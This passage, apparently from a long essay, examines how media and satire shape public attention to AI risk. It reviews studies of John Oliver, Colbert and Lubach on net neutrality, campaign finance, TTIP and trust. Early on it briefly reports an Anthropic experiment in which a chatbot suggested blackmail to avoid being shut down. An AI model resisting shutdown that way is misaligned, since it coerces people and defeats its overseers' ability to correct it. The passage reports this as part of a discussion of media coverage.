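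These advocates have changed their methods accordingly. For about a decade, wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take the risk seriously. Now the money also goes to video makers. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and a fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60% of their output over eight weeks to AI's effects on society. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got about 8,000 views in total over 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million.

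Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the fellows that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He then found a detail in the research paper that let him replace "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. His story gives some support to both complaints. The subject failed when he presented it plainly, which fits Miotti's awareness gap, and it succeeded through the kind of drama that Bode says gets too much attention.

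Ladish and Miotti don't blame coverage of present harms for the gap. The stronger complaint, that familiar harms crowd out a worse one, assumes people would worry more about extinction if they heard less about jobs. But people may have heard the argument about extinction and found it unconvincing. Hank Green, the science presenter whose channel ran a sponsored episode for ControlAI, said he takes all these views seriously but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

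Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, told the paper that so much money has polarised the field. She said it has made policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it, at a time when civil rights need more attention.

### The argument that the risks are linked

In September 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future published a statement titled *Don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues similarly that AI risks many catastrophic harms even if it doesn't cause extinction, and questions why private companies should have so much power over the future. On this view, unsupervised corporate power lies behind both the risk of extinction and the other harms, so a reporter who investigates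 a company's reckless chatbot is also investigating how the company would handle something more dangerous.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper by philosophers, argues that some catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers already study. Its example is AI that undermines democratic processes until people lose political power permanently. It adds that research on making systems robust and understanding how they work internally concerns present systems as much as future ones.

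Smaller harms might also add up to a disaster. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights accumulate until society collapses. In another, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, people gradually lose influence as AI takes over work, culture and government. If either is right, a story about job losses or surveillance may already be about existential risk. Jedlička objects that both scenarios leave out the possibility that people will notice what is happening and organise against it. The scenarios are also less closely linked to extinction, because a society can collapse without everyone dying.

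*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that AI ethics papers concentrate on bias, fairness, labour and the environment, while AI safety papers focus on methods such as inspecting a model's internal workings. It also found problems and remedies common to both fields. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) proposes joint research programmes and venues.

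Testing is one possible common remedy. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group, said that New York's RAISE Act would make companies write safety plans against AI's deadliest harms, and it included chatbots "already claiming young people's lives" among those harms. The group was defending the bill's sponsor against attacks from an industry-funded committee, so its description is also campaign material.

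Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* argues that big technology companies have grown for 25 years by leaving other people to bear the harm their products cause. A company that expects to pay damages when its chatbot harms a child has a reason to test the next model more carefully, and that testing might also catch worse dangers. But courts award damages only after harm occurs, so they could not provide a remedy for human extinction. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, cites liability as a reason to do without a regulatory approval process.

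People who disagree about the dangers of AI can still agree on remedies. Labour unions, a conservative think tank and people who fear extinction signed a declaration on AI that called for "Accountability for AI companies". The alliance is uneasy, however. A host of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 praised the union leaders at a press conference held by Senator Bernie Sanders but disliked the "doomer shibboleths" in the senator's opening remarks.

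### What evidence each claim needs

To test whether extinction stories distract people from AI's present harms, an experimenter could randomly assign some readers to them and check whether those readers become less concerned about present harms than others. That experiment would not cover editors and legislators, who have limited pages and hearings and could neglect deepfakes even if the public worried about both deepfakes and extinction. Researchers would also need to know whether coverage and bills on present harms fell below the level they would have reached without the extinction stories.

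The claim that the warnings benefit companies needs separate evidence. Investment, sales or share prices would have to rise faster after warnings than before, or new rules would have to burden small competitors more than the companies that asked for them. Proving a deliberate strategy would take something like internal documents, because sincere and cynical warnings can have the same effect on investors.

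To show that coverage of familiar harms draws public attention away from the risk of losing control of AI, researchers would need to find that concern about that risk drops when a deepfake scandal or a wave of layoffs fills the news. They would also need a standard for how much coverage the risk deserves, which is harder to set because it depends on how likely the loss of control is, and that is disputed.

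Someone who believes the risks are linked should expect a story about either danger to raise concern about both. The best evidence for a link would be a law that reduced both kinds of risk. For example, legislators might require a safety test because of harm to teenagers, and that test might later stop a company from releasing a model its staff could not control. A survey showing that the same people worry about deepfakes and extinction wouldn't be enough, since some people worry about everything.

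## What studies find about attention and knowledge

The people arguing over AI coverage all assume that the media can steer public attention. Nobody appears to have tested this with a comedy segment about AI, so the best evidence comes from satire on other technical subjects: net neutrality, campaign finance, a trade agreement and gene editing. Researchers have looked for effects on knowledge, usually measured with factual questions, and on salience, which is how important people think an issue is. The evidence that satire teaches people facts is much stronger than the evidence that it makes an issue seem more important.

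### Learning from a single clip

In a January 2016 experiment with 296 people, Becker and Bode compared the effects of net neutrality coverage from John Oliver's programme and from ABC News (*Satire as a Source for Learning?*, 2018). Oliver's viewers learned as much as the news viewers, but the news did more to convince people that the issue was important.

The timing may have weakened both results. By then the Federal Communications Commission had adopted its rules, and Oliver's segment had been on YouTube for a year and a half. Some participants had probably already seen it, and others may have thought the matter was settled.

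Still, satire's weaker effect than news on perceived importance is a problem for the optimists, because agenda setting concerns how important people think an issue is. One possible reason for the difference is that viewers of a newscast can assume an editor thought the story deserved the time, whereas a comedian may have picked it for the jokes. Burgers and Brugman's meta-analysis, *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022), gives this some support. It pooled 70 experiments with 22,969 participants and found that audiences discounted satire more than regular news, meaning they were readier to dismiss the message as only a joke. People learned more from satire than from material with no relevant information, but no more than from regular news with similar content.

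Satire adds little for people who already watch the news, but those who avoid the news would realistically watch another entertainment programme instead of Oliver. For them, the right comparison is with irrelevant material.

*CRISPR is easy* (Eichmeier and Xenos, 2024) compared satire with both news and unrelated entertainment, on a subject that resembles AI more closely than net neutrality does. CRISPR is a technique for altering DNA that raises hopes of cures along with ethical worries that regulators have not resolved. In May 2020, 303 workers from MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each watched one of three videos: a clip of about four minutes from John Oliver's 2018 episode on gene editing, a clip of similar length and content from the news programme *60 Minutes*, or a video of the chef Ina Garten baking a coconut cake.

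Participants then chose an article to read, on gene editing, Saturn's moons or celebrity wealth. They rated how well informed they felt and had 15 seconds to answer each of three factual questions.

| Result | Oliver | *60 Minutes* | Cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that CRISPR makes editing DNA easy | 84% | 90% | 72% |
| Knew that it could help cure diseases | 94% | 93% | 68% |
| Knew that it was not ready for wide use | 79% | 84% | 66% |
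| How informed they felt, from 1 to 5 | 2.30 | 2.41 | 1.89 |
| Chose the article on gene editing | 52% | 55% | 49% |

"Don't know" answers count as wrong in these percentages, which partly explains the cake group's low scores. Eichmeier and Xenos left those answers out of their statistical models. In those models, Oliver's clip made a clear difference across the whole group only on the question about cures. Excluding those answers probably understates the learning, since a viewer who goes from "don't know" to the right answer has learned something.

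The experiment measured attention by which article people chose to read. Viewers of Oliver's clip knew more and felt better informed, but they were no more likely to read further, and the small differences in the last row could easily be chance. Eichmeier and Xenos contrast this with a 2009 experiment by Xenos and Becker, in which people who saw a *Daily Show* clip about the Iraq war were more likely to pick articles on foreign policy afterwards. One difference is that about half the cake group chose the gene-editing article anyway, perhaps because nearly three quarters of the sample were already fairly or very interested in science, so there were few uninterested people for the clip to influence.

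Oliver's clip may have helped the less interested viewers a little. Among the least interested, the estimated chance of correctly answering whether CRISPR makes editing easy was 95% for people who saw the clip and 89% for people who saw the cake. Among the most interested, it was 85% with the clip and 93% with the cake. The gain among the least interested was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, so this is weak support for Matthew Baum's idea that entertainment informs people who would otherwise stay away. Eichmeier and Xenos suggest that an analogy might have helped. In Oliver's clip, a CRISPR pioneer compared gene editing to cutting and pasting in a word processor, while the *60 Minutes* reporter just said it was easy.

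All three questions offered the right answer as an option, so they tested recognition, which is easier than recalling a fact unprompted. Satire may be less effective at helping people recall facts. Eichmeier and Xenos cite a study of coverage of John Roberts's nomination to the Supreme Court, in which news viewers could recall how the nomination worked, where Roberts stood on issues and some personal details, while comedy viewers recalled only the personal details.

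### What viewers had heard about net neutrality

Because people in an experiment watch what the researcher shows them, Brewer and colleagues used two national telephone surveys to study people who chose to watch Oliver. The surveys covered 900 adults in October 2014 and 901 in November 2015. Interviewers mentioned the new rules for internet providers and asked how much people had heard about them. In 2014, 11% said they had heard a lot, 44% a little and 45% nothing at all. A year later the figures were 14%, 47% and 39%. Between the surveys, President Obama called for strong rules, the Commission approved them, and Oliver returned to the subject, but the share who had heard a lot rose by only three percentage points.

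Oliver's viewers had heard considerably more than other people. Brewer and colleagues scored how often each person watched, from 0 for never to 3 for regularly. They estimated how the odds of having heard more rose with each step among people of similar age, sex, education, politics and media habits. For *Last Week Tonight*, the coefficient in 2014 was 0.39, so each step multiplied the odds by about 1.5. A regular viewer's odds were roughly three times those of someone who never watched.

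*The Colbert Report* came close, with a coefficient of 0.37, while daily newspapers had a coefficient of 0.20 and network evening news had no detectable relationship with familiarity. The pattern held the following year, when Oliver's coefficient was 0.33.

These figures cannot show that Oliver informed anyone. Each person answered only once, so the surveys don't show what Oliver's viewers had heard about net neutrality before they started watching him. Someone might have read about it on a technology forum, followed a link to the clip and then become a regular viewer. The survey would record a well-informed fan, just as it would if he had learned everything from the programme. A second survey a year later does not solve this, because it reached different people, and the first took place more than four months after Oliver's main segment.

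Statistical controls adjust only for the differences that researchers measure. Users of streaming services such as Netflix were also more likely to have heard about the rules, with a coefficient of 0.48 in 2014. They may have been more interested in technology, which might also draw people to a programme that attacks cable companies. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge that political attitudes, technical skills and demographics could all influence who watches.

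Journalists were less careful with the same survey. Quartz's *Fox News viewers are the least informed about net neutrality* reported that 74% of Oliver's viewers knew about the proposed rules, against 52% of Fox News viewers, and concluded, "Where cable news fails, satire succeeds." Techdirt's *Yet Another Study Shows US Satire Programs Do A Better Job Informing* (2014) treated the gap the same way. But when Brewer and colleagues compared otherwise similar people, watching Fox had no significant relationship with familiarity in 2014, and in 2015 Fox viewers had, if anything, heard slightly more than others. Becker and Bode's experiment, a better guide to how well satire informs people, found that it did so about as well as the news.

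The surveys included one randomised experiment, in which interviewers told half of the respondents, "Some people call this issue net neutrality." In 2015, people who heard this were less likely to say they knew about the issue (coefficient −0.40). The 2014 effect was in the same direction but too small to be sure of. The result gives some support to Oliver's argument that advocates should replace the term with a ruder one about cable companies. People who had followed the dispute over internet providers may not have recognised it by its official name.

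### Knowing more and agreeing more

In 2015 Brewer and colleagues also asked 719 internet users whether they favoured "government regulations to achieve net neutrality". More were against (48%) than in favour (36%), and 16% did not answer. The survey took place more than a year after Oliver's segment and eight months after the Commission approved the rules he wanted.

The wording probably reduced support for the rules. Techdirt reported that 86% of one group of respondents in the 2014 survey opposed "fast lanes". Many Americans seem to have disliked both fast lanes and government regulation, although a ban on fast lanes is a government regulation. A YouGov poll from November 2014, cited by Brewer and colleagues, also asked about government regulation and found 34% in favour, 28% against and 38% with no opinion. The two polls handled undecided people differently, so comparing them cannot establish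 that opposition grew, but neither shows that the public had come to agree with Oliver.

Oliver's regular viewers were more favourable. On a scale from 0 for strong opposition to 3 for strong support, the average was 0.21 points higher with each step up in viewing, a difference of about 0.6 points between people who never watched and regular viewers. Watching Oliver accounted for 3% of the variation in opinion, compared with 2% for watching Fox, whose viewers were less supportive. Education, sex, age, ideology, party and political interest together accounted for 16%.

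The three per cent figure is small partly because most Americans never watched the programme. Even if watching made a large difference to the minority who did, it could not explain much of the difference between people in general. Causation is again uncertain, since people who already supported the rules had good reason to enjoy Oliver's attack on their opponents.

Among people who never watched Oliver, regular Fox viewers scored lower on the support scale than those who never watched Fox (0.69 compared with 1.14). Surprisingly, among Oliver's regular viewers, those who also watched Fox regularly scored higher than those who never did (1.83 compared with 1.56). Brewer and colleagues suggest that Oliver's arguments may have led viewers to reinterpret Fox's critical coverage. That would fit their idea that satire helps people turn what they have learned elsewhere into an opinion.

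But only 12% of people who watched Fox sometimes or regularly also watched Oliver that often, so the result probably rests on a few dozen people. Those people also tended to be more Democratic than other respondents. Some may have been Democrats who watched Fox to see what the other side was saying and would have supported the rules anyway. Brewer and colleagues did not find the same pattern with other news sources. Watching Oliver also did not strengthen the link between following the news and having heard about the rules.

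### A story that ran for months

Oliver returned to net neutrality only occasionally, but Stephen Colbert turned campaign finance into a running story in which viewers saw him use the loopholes he was mocking. In March 2011 he invited Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, to advise him on setting up a political action committee. With Potter's help, Colbert created a super PAC, which can accept unlimited corporate donations as long as it is not affiliated with a candidate. He then set up a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit, which could take anonymous donations and pass them on to the super PAC.

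Bruce Hardy and three colleagues surveyed 1,232 adults by telephone in December 2012, soon after the presidential election. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summary, *Stephen Colbert's Civics Lesson* (2014), Colbert's viewers knew more about super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups than people who relied on CNN, Fox News, MSNBC, network news, talk radio or newspapers. Newspaper readers, talk radio listeners and Fox viewers also knew more than others, but the difference was smaller. The journal article, *Stephen Colbert's Civic Lesson*, adds that Colbert's viewers also believed that they knew more.

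Factual questions measure knowledge better than asking people how much they have heard, because people can overrate their own knowledge. The study is otherwise open to the same objection as the net neutrality surveys. Hardy and colleagues write that watching Colbert "increased" knowledge, but they interviewed people only once, and those who watched months of jokes about election law may already have been interested in it.

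Hardy credited the humour and the story that continued from one episode to the next. Most news stories give the main point first, which the article compares to hearing the punchline before the joke. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also mentions a 2008 study in which viewers learned less about the Supreme Court nomination process from *The Daily Show* than from traditional news, and argues that Colbert succeeded because he took part in the events. That is plausible, but repetition could explain the result just as well, since a programme that keeps returning to a subject gives people many chances to learn it, whether or not the host is funny.

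### Two Dutch episodes and a trade agreement

The best evidence that satire can raise attention comes from *Agenda-Setting With Satire*, Mark Boukes's study of the two *Zondag met Lubach* episodes about the TTIP trade agreement. He surveyed the same people twice, which the American telephone surveys did not do, and found that watching the programme increased what people knew about TTIP. Viewers may also have been reading more about the subject in those weeks, which a panel survey cannot rule out. His randomised experiment could rule that out, and people who watched the programme in it felt they understood TTIP better. Those who felt they understood it better also considered it more important.

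The evidence that satire makes people feel they understand an issue is stronger than the evidence that this feeling makes them consider the issue important. Boukes could randomly assign who watched, but not who felt they understood the trade agreement afterward, and people who already cared about trade might have felt this more readily. Eichmeier and Xenos's experiment also suggests caution, because Oliver's viewers felt better informed about gene editing but were not significantly more likely than the cake group to choose an article about it, although choosing an article is a stricter test than rating an issue as important.

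Boukes's result also seems to conflict with Becker and Bode's finding that news made an issue seem more important than satire did. Both can be right if satire makes an issue seem more important than no coverage does, but less important than a news report does.

The third study found that public attention to TTIP rose for a short while after the episodes, and attention among politicians rose for much longer. Boukes and colleagues later studied the drama *Borgen* using a model from this work, in which the effect shrinks to a third of its size each week. If an episode prompted 900 extra searches in its first week, it would prompt 300 in the second, 100 in the third and about 33 in the fourth. At that rate, most of the public effect is gone within a month, and American agencies often allow more time than that for public comments.

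The longer political effect might mean that political action does not depend on continued public interest. Once a member of parliament has asked a question or promised to look into a matter, parliamentary procedure can keep it active after voters stop paying attention. Anthony Downs made a similar observation about agencies that outlast the public alarm that led to their creation. A Dutch student thesis, *‘JUST JOKING?’*, also linked the subjects of *Zondag met Lubach* to the parliamentary agenda. But the programme takes many of its subjects from politics, so either could be influencing the other.

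Campaigners are the main rival explanation for the TTIP results. According to *How interest groups influence public opinion*, organisations such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth encouraged European opposition to the agreement from early on, and the protests forced the EU to change its approach. The Transnational Institute (TNI), a research and advocacy group, was also campaigning. On its page about an episode of *Zondag met Lubach*, TNI mentions that it and other organisations had published an article in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* a few days earlier, arguing that CETA, the EU's agreement with Canada, would bring in TTIP through the back door. A graph of public attention cannot easily separate a comedian's effect from that of campaigners who take up the same subject in the same week, though the experiment can.

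A segment's effect on national attention also depends on how many people see it. Boukes and colleagues note that the Dutch episodes drew a large share of the national audience. *Last Week Tonight* is on a subscription channel, and Americans in the 2015 survey averaged only 0.41 for watching it, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (regularly). An equally persuasive American segment would therefore affect national attention much less, unless the news or social media spread it further.

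### Which issues gain most, and whether AI is one

Boukes and colleagues cite earlier research finding that media attention had the greatest effect on issues people did not yet know well, and that fiction has the most influence on the least knowledgeable viewers. Shoppers already know about high prices without hearing about them from a comedian, but most people can learn about a trade agreement or a telecommunications rule only from the media. Net neutrality, super PACs and TTIP were all unfamiliar issues of this kind. In October 2014, 45% of Americans had heard nothing about the net neutrality rules.

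These cases are weaker evidence of a link between obscurity and attention than they seem, because researchers chose them after a satirist had made them famous. Comedians have presumably covered many other obscure subjects without any noticeable result, and nobody has studied those. Boukes and colleagues analysed every episode of *Borgen* and found that obscurity did not predict which subjects gained attention, although a drama that moves to a new topic each week may work differently from satire.

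An issue can also be obscure to one audience and familiar to another. The network evening newscasts barely mentioned net neutrality in 2014 and 2015. Brewer and colleagues sampled a random quarter of newspaper coverage from those years and found 40 stories in the *New York Times* alone, which implies the paper ran about 160. So Oliver was explaining an issue that regular readers of the paper had seen many times but television viewers had hardly seen.

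People may not know a particular fact even about a heavily covered subject. Climate change was well known in 2015, but the extent of scientific agreement about it apparently was not. That year Brewer and McKnight tested a segment in which John Oliver staged a "statistically representative climate change debate", meant to show how few scientists dispute that people are warming the planet. Television debates had often given each side one speaker. Viewers randomly assigned to watch the segment became more certain that global warming was happening. National Geographic's *To challenge misguided beliefs about science, try satire* adds that the segment affected how viewers saw climate science itself. A comedian could not honestly stage the same scene about extinction from AI, because researchers are divided about how likely it is.

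Newspapers cover AI constantly, and a segment explaining what a chatbot is would teach most viewers very little. In Boukes's experiment, a sense of new understanding went with seeing an issue as more important. That sense may be harder to produce for AI, because people who use a chatbot every day may already feel that they understand it. Although AI in general is familiar to nearly everyone, it is not salient, since hardly any Americans name it as the country's most important problem.

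Specific decisions about AI are more like the cases where satire seems to have worked. Net neutrality was a narrow question about something everybody used. The closest equivalents in AI now are a clause in a state bill, an agency's request for comments on a safety rule or a county hearing on a data centre. Few people have heard of any given one, so a good explanation could be most of what they ever learn about it. The naming experiment suggests that the explanation should also avoid the official title.

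It is harder to tell how well the public understands the danger of losing control of AI. Campaigners such as Andrea Miotti of ControlAI think the public has not heard the argument, and if so, a comedian could teach it to a great many people. Surveys that ask only how worried people are cannot show whether these campaigners are right. A better survey would ask people to explain why some researchers are afraid, and then whether they share the fear. A satirical segment might teach something to people who could not explain it, but those who could and were still not worried would need more than a clear explanation to change their minds.

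## Whether satire lowers trust or changes minds

Besides explaining an issue, a satirist usually tells viewers that somebody in charge is foolish or dishonest. Viewers might draw that conclusion about one politician or about all of them. The difference matters if distrust discourages people from writing to a regulator.

### The *Daily Show* effect

Baumgartner and Morris (2006), in *The Daily Show Effect*, tested how satire affected college students' political attitudes, using coverage of the 2004 presidential election. One group watched clips of Jon Stewart joking about George W. Bush and John Kerry, and another watched campaign coverage from the *CBS Evening News*. Stewart's viewers tended to rate both candidates lower, even after the researchers allowed for which party they supported. They also trusted the electoral system less and were more cynical about the news media, but they felt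 more confident that they could understand politics.

That confidence is hard to interpret. Baumgartner and Morris cite a 1995 study by Hollander, which found that entertainment talk programmes led people to overestimate how much they knew. But Stephen Colbert's viewers correctly believed that they knew more about campaign finance than other people did.

The two researchers suggested that a low opinion of the candidates might keep young people from voting. A *Washington Post* headline then read, "Jon Stewart, Enemy of Democracy?" In Bohemian's *Minor Threat* (2006), Morris protested that "at no time did we ever say that Jon Stewart is poisoning democracy". But the paper came fairly close to saying so, since its abstract says the programme may be "driving down support for political institutions and leaders" among people who were already unlikely to take part in politics.

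Students may be unusually easy to influence. Burgers and Brugman's meta-analysis of satirical news found that it persuaded students more than the general population. Satire can also have opposite effects on younger and older people. Boukes and LaMarre (2023) found that one-sided satire targeting people's own country made younger Americans less patriotic and older Americans more patriotic, but did not change how patriotic the Dutch were. Researchers testing only American students would have concluded that satire makes Americans less patriotic.

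Results also depend on the programme and election studied. Researchers studying the 2008 election found that satire affected viewers' ratings only of the opposing party's candidates. Baumgartner and Morris (2011), in *The 2008 Presidential Primaries*, note that Jay Leno and David Letterman mocked presidents of both parties, while Stewart and Colbert were distinctly partisan.

Gentler entertainment can improve people's opinion of politicians. Matthew Baum found in 2005 that people with little interest in politics liked the other party's presidential candidates more after seeing them on talk shows. When Bush appeared with Oprah Winfrey, they discussed his favourite food and the birth of his daughters. Baum's finding suggests that mockery, rather than entertainment in general, lowered the students' ratings.

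### How a joke can help or hurt an argument

People who hear a political argument they dislike usually think of objections to it, which researchers call counterarguing. Satire may interfere with this because viewers who are enjoying a story don't want to spoil it by arguing, and because working out an ironic joke takes mental effort they could otherwise use to find faults.

*At odds* (Boukes, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2015) compared satire with regular news in an experiment. Satire absorbed young adults more than news did, and this difference was larger for them than for older people. Absorbed viewers disputed the satire's message less, and as a result thought worse of its target. But viewers who found the satire funny thought better of the target, especially if they already agreed with the satirist or knew little about the subject. A very funny segment may therefore please a satirist's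 allies while softening their view of its target.

Viewers may also discount the satirist's point as just a joke. In an experiment published in 2007, 212 undergraduates each read one of four monologues by the comedian Bill Maher. In general, students who found the monologue funnier liked Maher more, read more closely and argued back less, but were also more likely to dismiss what he said.

The same researchers then gave 204 students a text based on a Chris Rock routine about the profit motive in medical research, in funnier and more serious versions. The funny version was no more persuasive at first, but a week later it had become more persuasive. Psychologists call this a sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that people remember what a message said after forgetting why they dismissed it.

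The serious versions were hard to write. In one monologue, Maher argued that gun policy should be based on the guns available to the Founding Fathers, so Americans should be allowed to carry muskets. This argument is absurd when stated seriously, and replacing it with a sensible argument for gun control would have changed the content as well as the tone. Experiments on satire often have this problem, because some satirical arguments work only as jokes.

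*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) pooled 89 studies of humour from many fields and found an overall correlation of 0.13 between humour and persuasion, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.23 for knowledge, 0.12 for attitudes and 0.09 for what people intended to do. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that humour accounted for, which was about 5% for knowledge and less than 1% for intentions. The paper did not find a sleeper effect, in which persuasion grows over time, so satirists have little reason to expect one.

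These effects are small, but that is normal in this field. The median correlation across 206 results from other persuasion research was 0.11. Walter and colleagues also found that adding humour made messages more persuasive only up to a point, after which it made them less persuasive.

Satire can provoke strong, opposing reactions even when its average effect is near zero. *The underlying mechanisms of the persuasiveness of different types of satirical news* (2024) reports six experiments with 3,139 people. Humorous messages increased agreement by amusing people and making them less angry, but reduced it because people discounted the messages more and felt less worried. These effects largely cancelled out.

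The loss of worry is a particular problem for anyone who wants comedians to warn the public about AI. A viewer could learn from a comedy segment why some researchers fear losing control of advanced systems, yet be less worried than if she had read about it in a newspaper.

### The voters who watched an episode about Geert Wilders

Most of these experiments measured opinions right after people saw a clip or read a text. Researchers in the Netherlands followed voters for months, surveying a representative sample four times between October 2016 and the parliamentary election of March 2017. They started with 2,144 people and ended with 1,351.

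On 19 February, between the second and third surveys, *Zondag met Lubach* broadcast a 19-minute segment about Geert Wilders, leader of the right-wing populist Freedom Party (PVV). Almost a million people watched it on television. The host, Arjen Lubach, argued that Wilders always named problems without explaining how he would solve them. Wilders wanted to close mosques and ban the Quran, which would have required a major change to the constitution. His party was 12 years old and its manifesto was 259 words long. Lubach asked viewers to reply to Wilders on Twitter with the hashtag #HoeDan, meaning "how, then?"

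The researchers compared the 26% of people who watched the programme at least once a month with those who never did, adjusting for each person's earlier opinion of the party. Viewers' stated likelihood of ever voting for the PVV, on a scale from 0 to 9, fell by 0.20 points relative to non-viewers. On scales from 0 to 6, their opinion of Wilders fell by 0.12 points and their rating of the party's ability to handle immigration fell by 0.20. The drop in willingness to vote for the party was still there at the election, more than three weeks after the broadcast.

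About 30% of the sample had said before the broadcast that they would vote for the PVV or were considering it. Viewers became significantly less willing to vote for the party only in this group. Among those who had never considered it, willingness averaged 0.53 out of 9 and could hardly go lower. Willingness also fell more among people who were cynical about politics. Opinions of Wilders and of his party's competence fell by similar amounts among sympathisers and everyone else.

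Viewers also became slightly less cynical about politics in general, whereas Baumgartner and Morris's students became more cynical. One possible reason is that Lubach contrasted Wilders with other politicians, pointing out that other parties explained their positions in the online guides that help Dutch voters choose, while the PVV refused to. A viewer could finish the segment thinking worse of Wilders and somewhat better of his rivals, whereas the students had seen Stewart joke about both main candidates.

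The effect on actual votes is less certain. Viewers' odds of voting for the PVV were 0.63 times those of non-viewers, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a more elaborate model, the programme reduced the PVV vote indirectly, by making people less willing to consider the party. The PVV still came second, with 13% of the vote.

Two of the three main drops in support only just passed the same threshold. The survey asked how often people watched the programme, not whether they had seen this episode, and viewers had chosen to watch. But the researchers found no significant sign that regular viewers had already been turning away from the PVV before the segment. The figures for sympathisers rest on few people. There were 375, so even if they watched as often as everyone else, only about a hundred would have been viewers.

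The researchers doubted that the same thing would happen in the United States. A Dutch voter disappointed in Wilders can choose another party that wants stricter immigration rules, but an American Republican would have to consider the Democrats. Dutch viewers also tend to see Lubach as an outsider rather than as left or right.

### Partisan audiences

Brugman, Burgers and Beukeboom (2025), in *More engagement equals more persuasion?*, describe American satirical news outlets as generally either liberal or conservative. They suggest that coalition government makes Dutch satirists more flexible, because a party in opposition one year may be in government the next.

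Late-night television in the United States leaned clearly against the Republicans in 2026. Carter called it arguably the most consistent source of criticism of President Trump and Republican policies in the media. The day after the midterm elections, the White House denounced Jimmy Kimmel on official stationery. Carter thinks the administration's earlier attempts to get Kimmel off the air, part of a wider conflict between the Federal Communications Commission and broadcasters, made him a bigger star. Carter reports that Kimmel and *The Daily Show* gained viewers over the past two seasons, while overall late-night ratings fell.

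Carter's figures do not divide viewers by party, so they do not show how many Republicans were watching. The 2015 telephone survey on net neutrality found little overlap between the audiences of Fox News and John Oliver, and the overlap may well have shrunk since then.

Burgers and Brugman found that satire persuaded Republicans more than other voters. Much American satire attacks the right, so the most likely explanation is that Democrats already agreed with it and had little reason to change their views, like the Dutch voters who would never have considered the PVV. Outside an experiment, though, the Republicans a liberal comedian could persuade are probably among the least likely to watch him.

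Satire can also correct people's beliefs without reducing hostility between political opponents. Boukes and Hameleers gave 849 people false information about crime rates, followed by a regular or satirical fact-check. The two were equally effective at making the false information less convincing. Neither reduced hostility towards the other side, and the satirical version increased it among those who already agreed with the correction.

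A partisan audience's trust in a regulator may therefore depend on who runs it. Oliver's fans had little reason to admire the Federal Communications Commission when its Republican chairman was repealing net neutrality rules, and more when its Democratic majority was adopting them. A poll taken after a segment could show trust falling because the comedian had discredited the agency or because his viewers disliked the party in charge.

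### From burgers to AI companies

Brugman and colleagues' experiments on corporate satire offer a close parallel to satire about an AI company. They gave each of 679 Americans and 675 Dutch people one of three kinds of article: satire adapted from *The Onion* suggesting that McDonald's was advertising healthier food to increase its profits, a neutral report on the same campaign, or a neutral report on sustainable clothing from Adidas.

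In both countries, people who had read the satire distrusted McDonald's more than those who had read a neutral report about the company. If the satire had damaged McDonald's reputation, they should also have distrusted it more than people who had read about Adidas, but that difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that the neutral report may have raised trust in McDonald's by passing on its message without criticism. There may also have been little trust left to lose, since Americans' average distrust of the company's commitment to healthy eating was 5.69 on a scale from 1 to 7.

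Readers who had more fun reading the satirical article distrusted the company less, as did those who found it more meaningful and thought-provoking. Brugman and colleagues think readers who enjoyed the article may have dismissed it as a joke.

An AI company that announces a new safety commitment is much like McDonald's announcing its healthier menu. If people respond the same way, a newspaper that simply reports the announcement will raise trust in the company, and a satirist who mocks it will prevent that gain without lowering trust below its starting level. A critical news report might have the same effect as satire, but the experiments did not include one. Most people also have far less experience of AI companies than of McDonald's, so their trust may be easier to raise or lower.

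Satire about a named company should be more likely to change opinions than satire about AI risk in general. In Burgers and Brugman's analysis, satire was more persuasive when it targeted people or organisations than when it targeted issues. A comedian who mocks a chief executive for breaking a promise should therefore be more persuasive than one who explains how humans might lose control of advanced AI, unless the explanation also blames somebody.

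*Wit meets wisdom*, by Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues, examines humour in scientists' Twitter posts about AI. Some of the posts were satirical and some gave AI human traits. People who were more amused found the scientists more likeable. That may help researchers who want people to listen to them, but liking a scientist who jokes about AI is different from trusting the company that builds it or the agency that oversees it.

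None of these experiments measured trust in AI companies or their regulators, and research on humour rarely measures trust. Miczo and Zhao (2026), in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 34 experiments and found that few looked at how people felt about others, including liking and trust. In an expanded review of 47 articles, they found that most experiments simply compared funny material with unfunny material, which makes it hard to tell whether the jokes, the criticism or the host's reputation produced an effect.

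It matters for regulation whether people lose trust in the company, the agency or both. Someone who stops trusting an AI company may want the government to step in. Someone who has also stopped trusting the government may think a new rule would be pointless, or that the company would end up writing it. The evidence so far is mixed. Stewart's jokes lowered trust in the electoral system as well as in the candidates, while Lubach's viewers turned against one politician and became less cynical about the rest.

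An experiment could separate trust in an AI company from trust in the agency responsible for it by randomly assigning people to watch satire about the company, satire about the agency, or an unrelated comedy clip. The researchers would ask about both kinds of trust right after the clip and again a few weeks later. They would need enough Republicans and Democrats in each group to compare the parties, and ideally would repeat the experiment after a change of administration.

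## Comment surges: who wrote them and what the agencies did

Satire can lead people to write to a regulator, regardless of how it affects their trust in the regulator. Americans sent so many comments about net neutrality that researchers could study the comments, including who organised them and how many were real.

### Getting viewers to act

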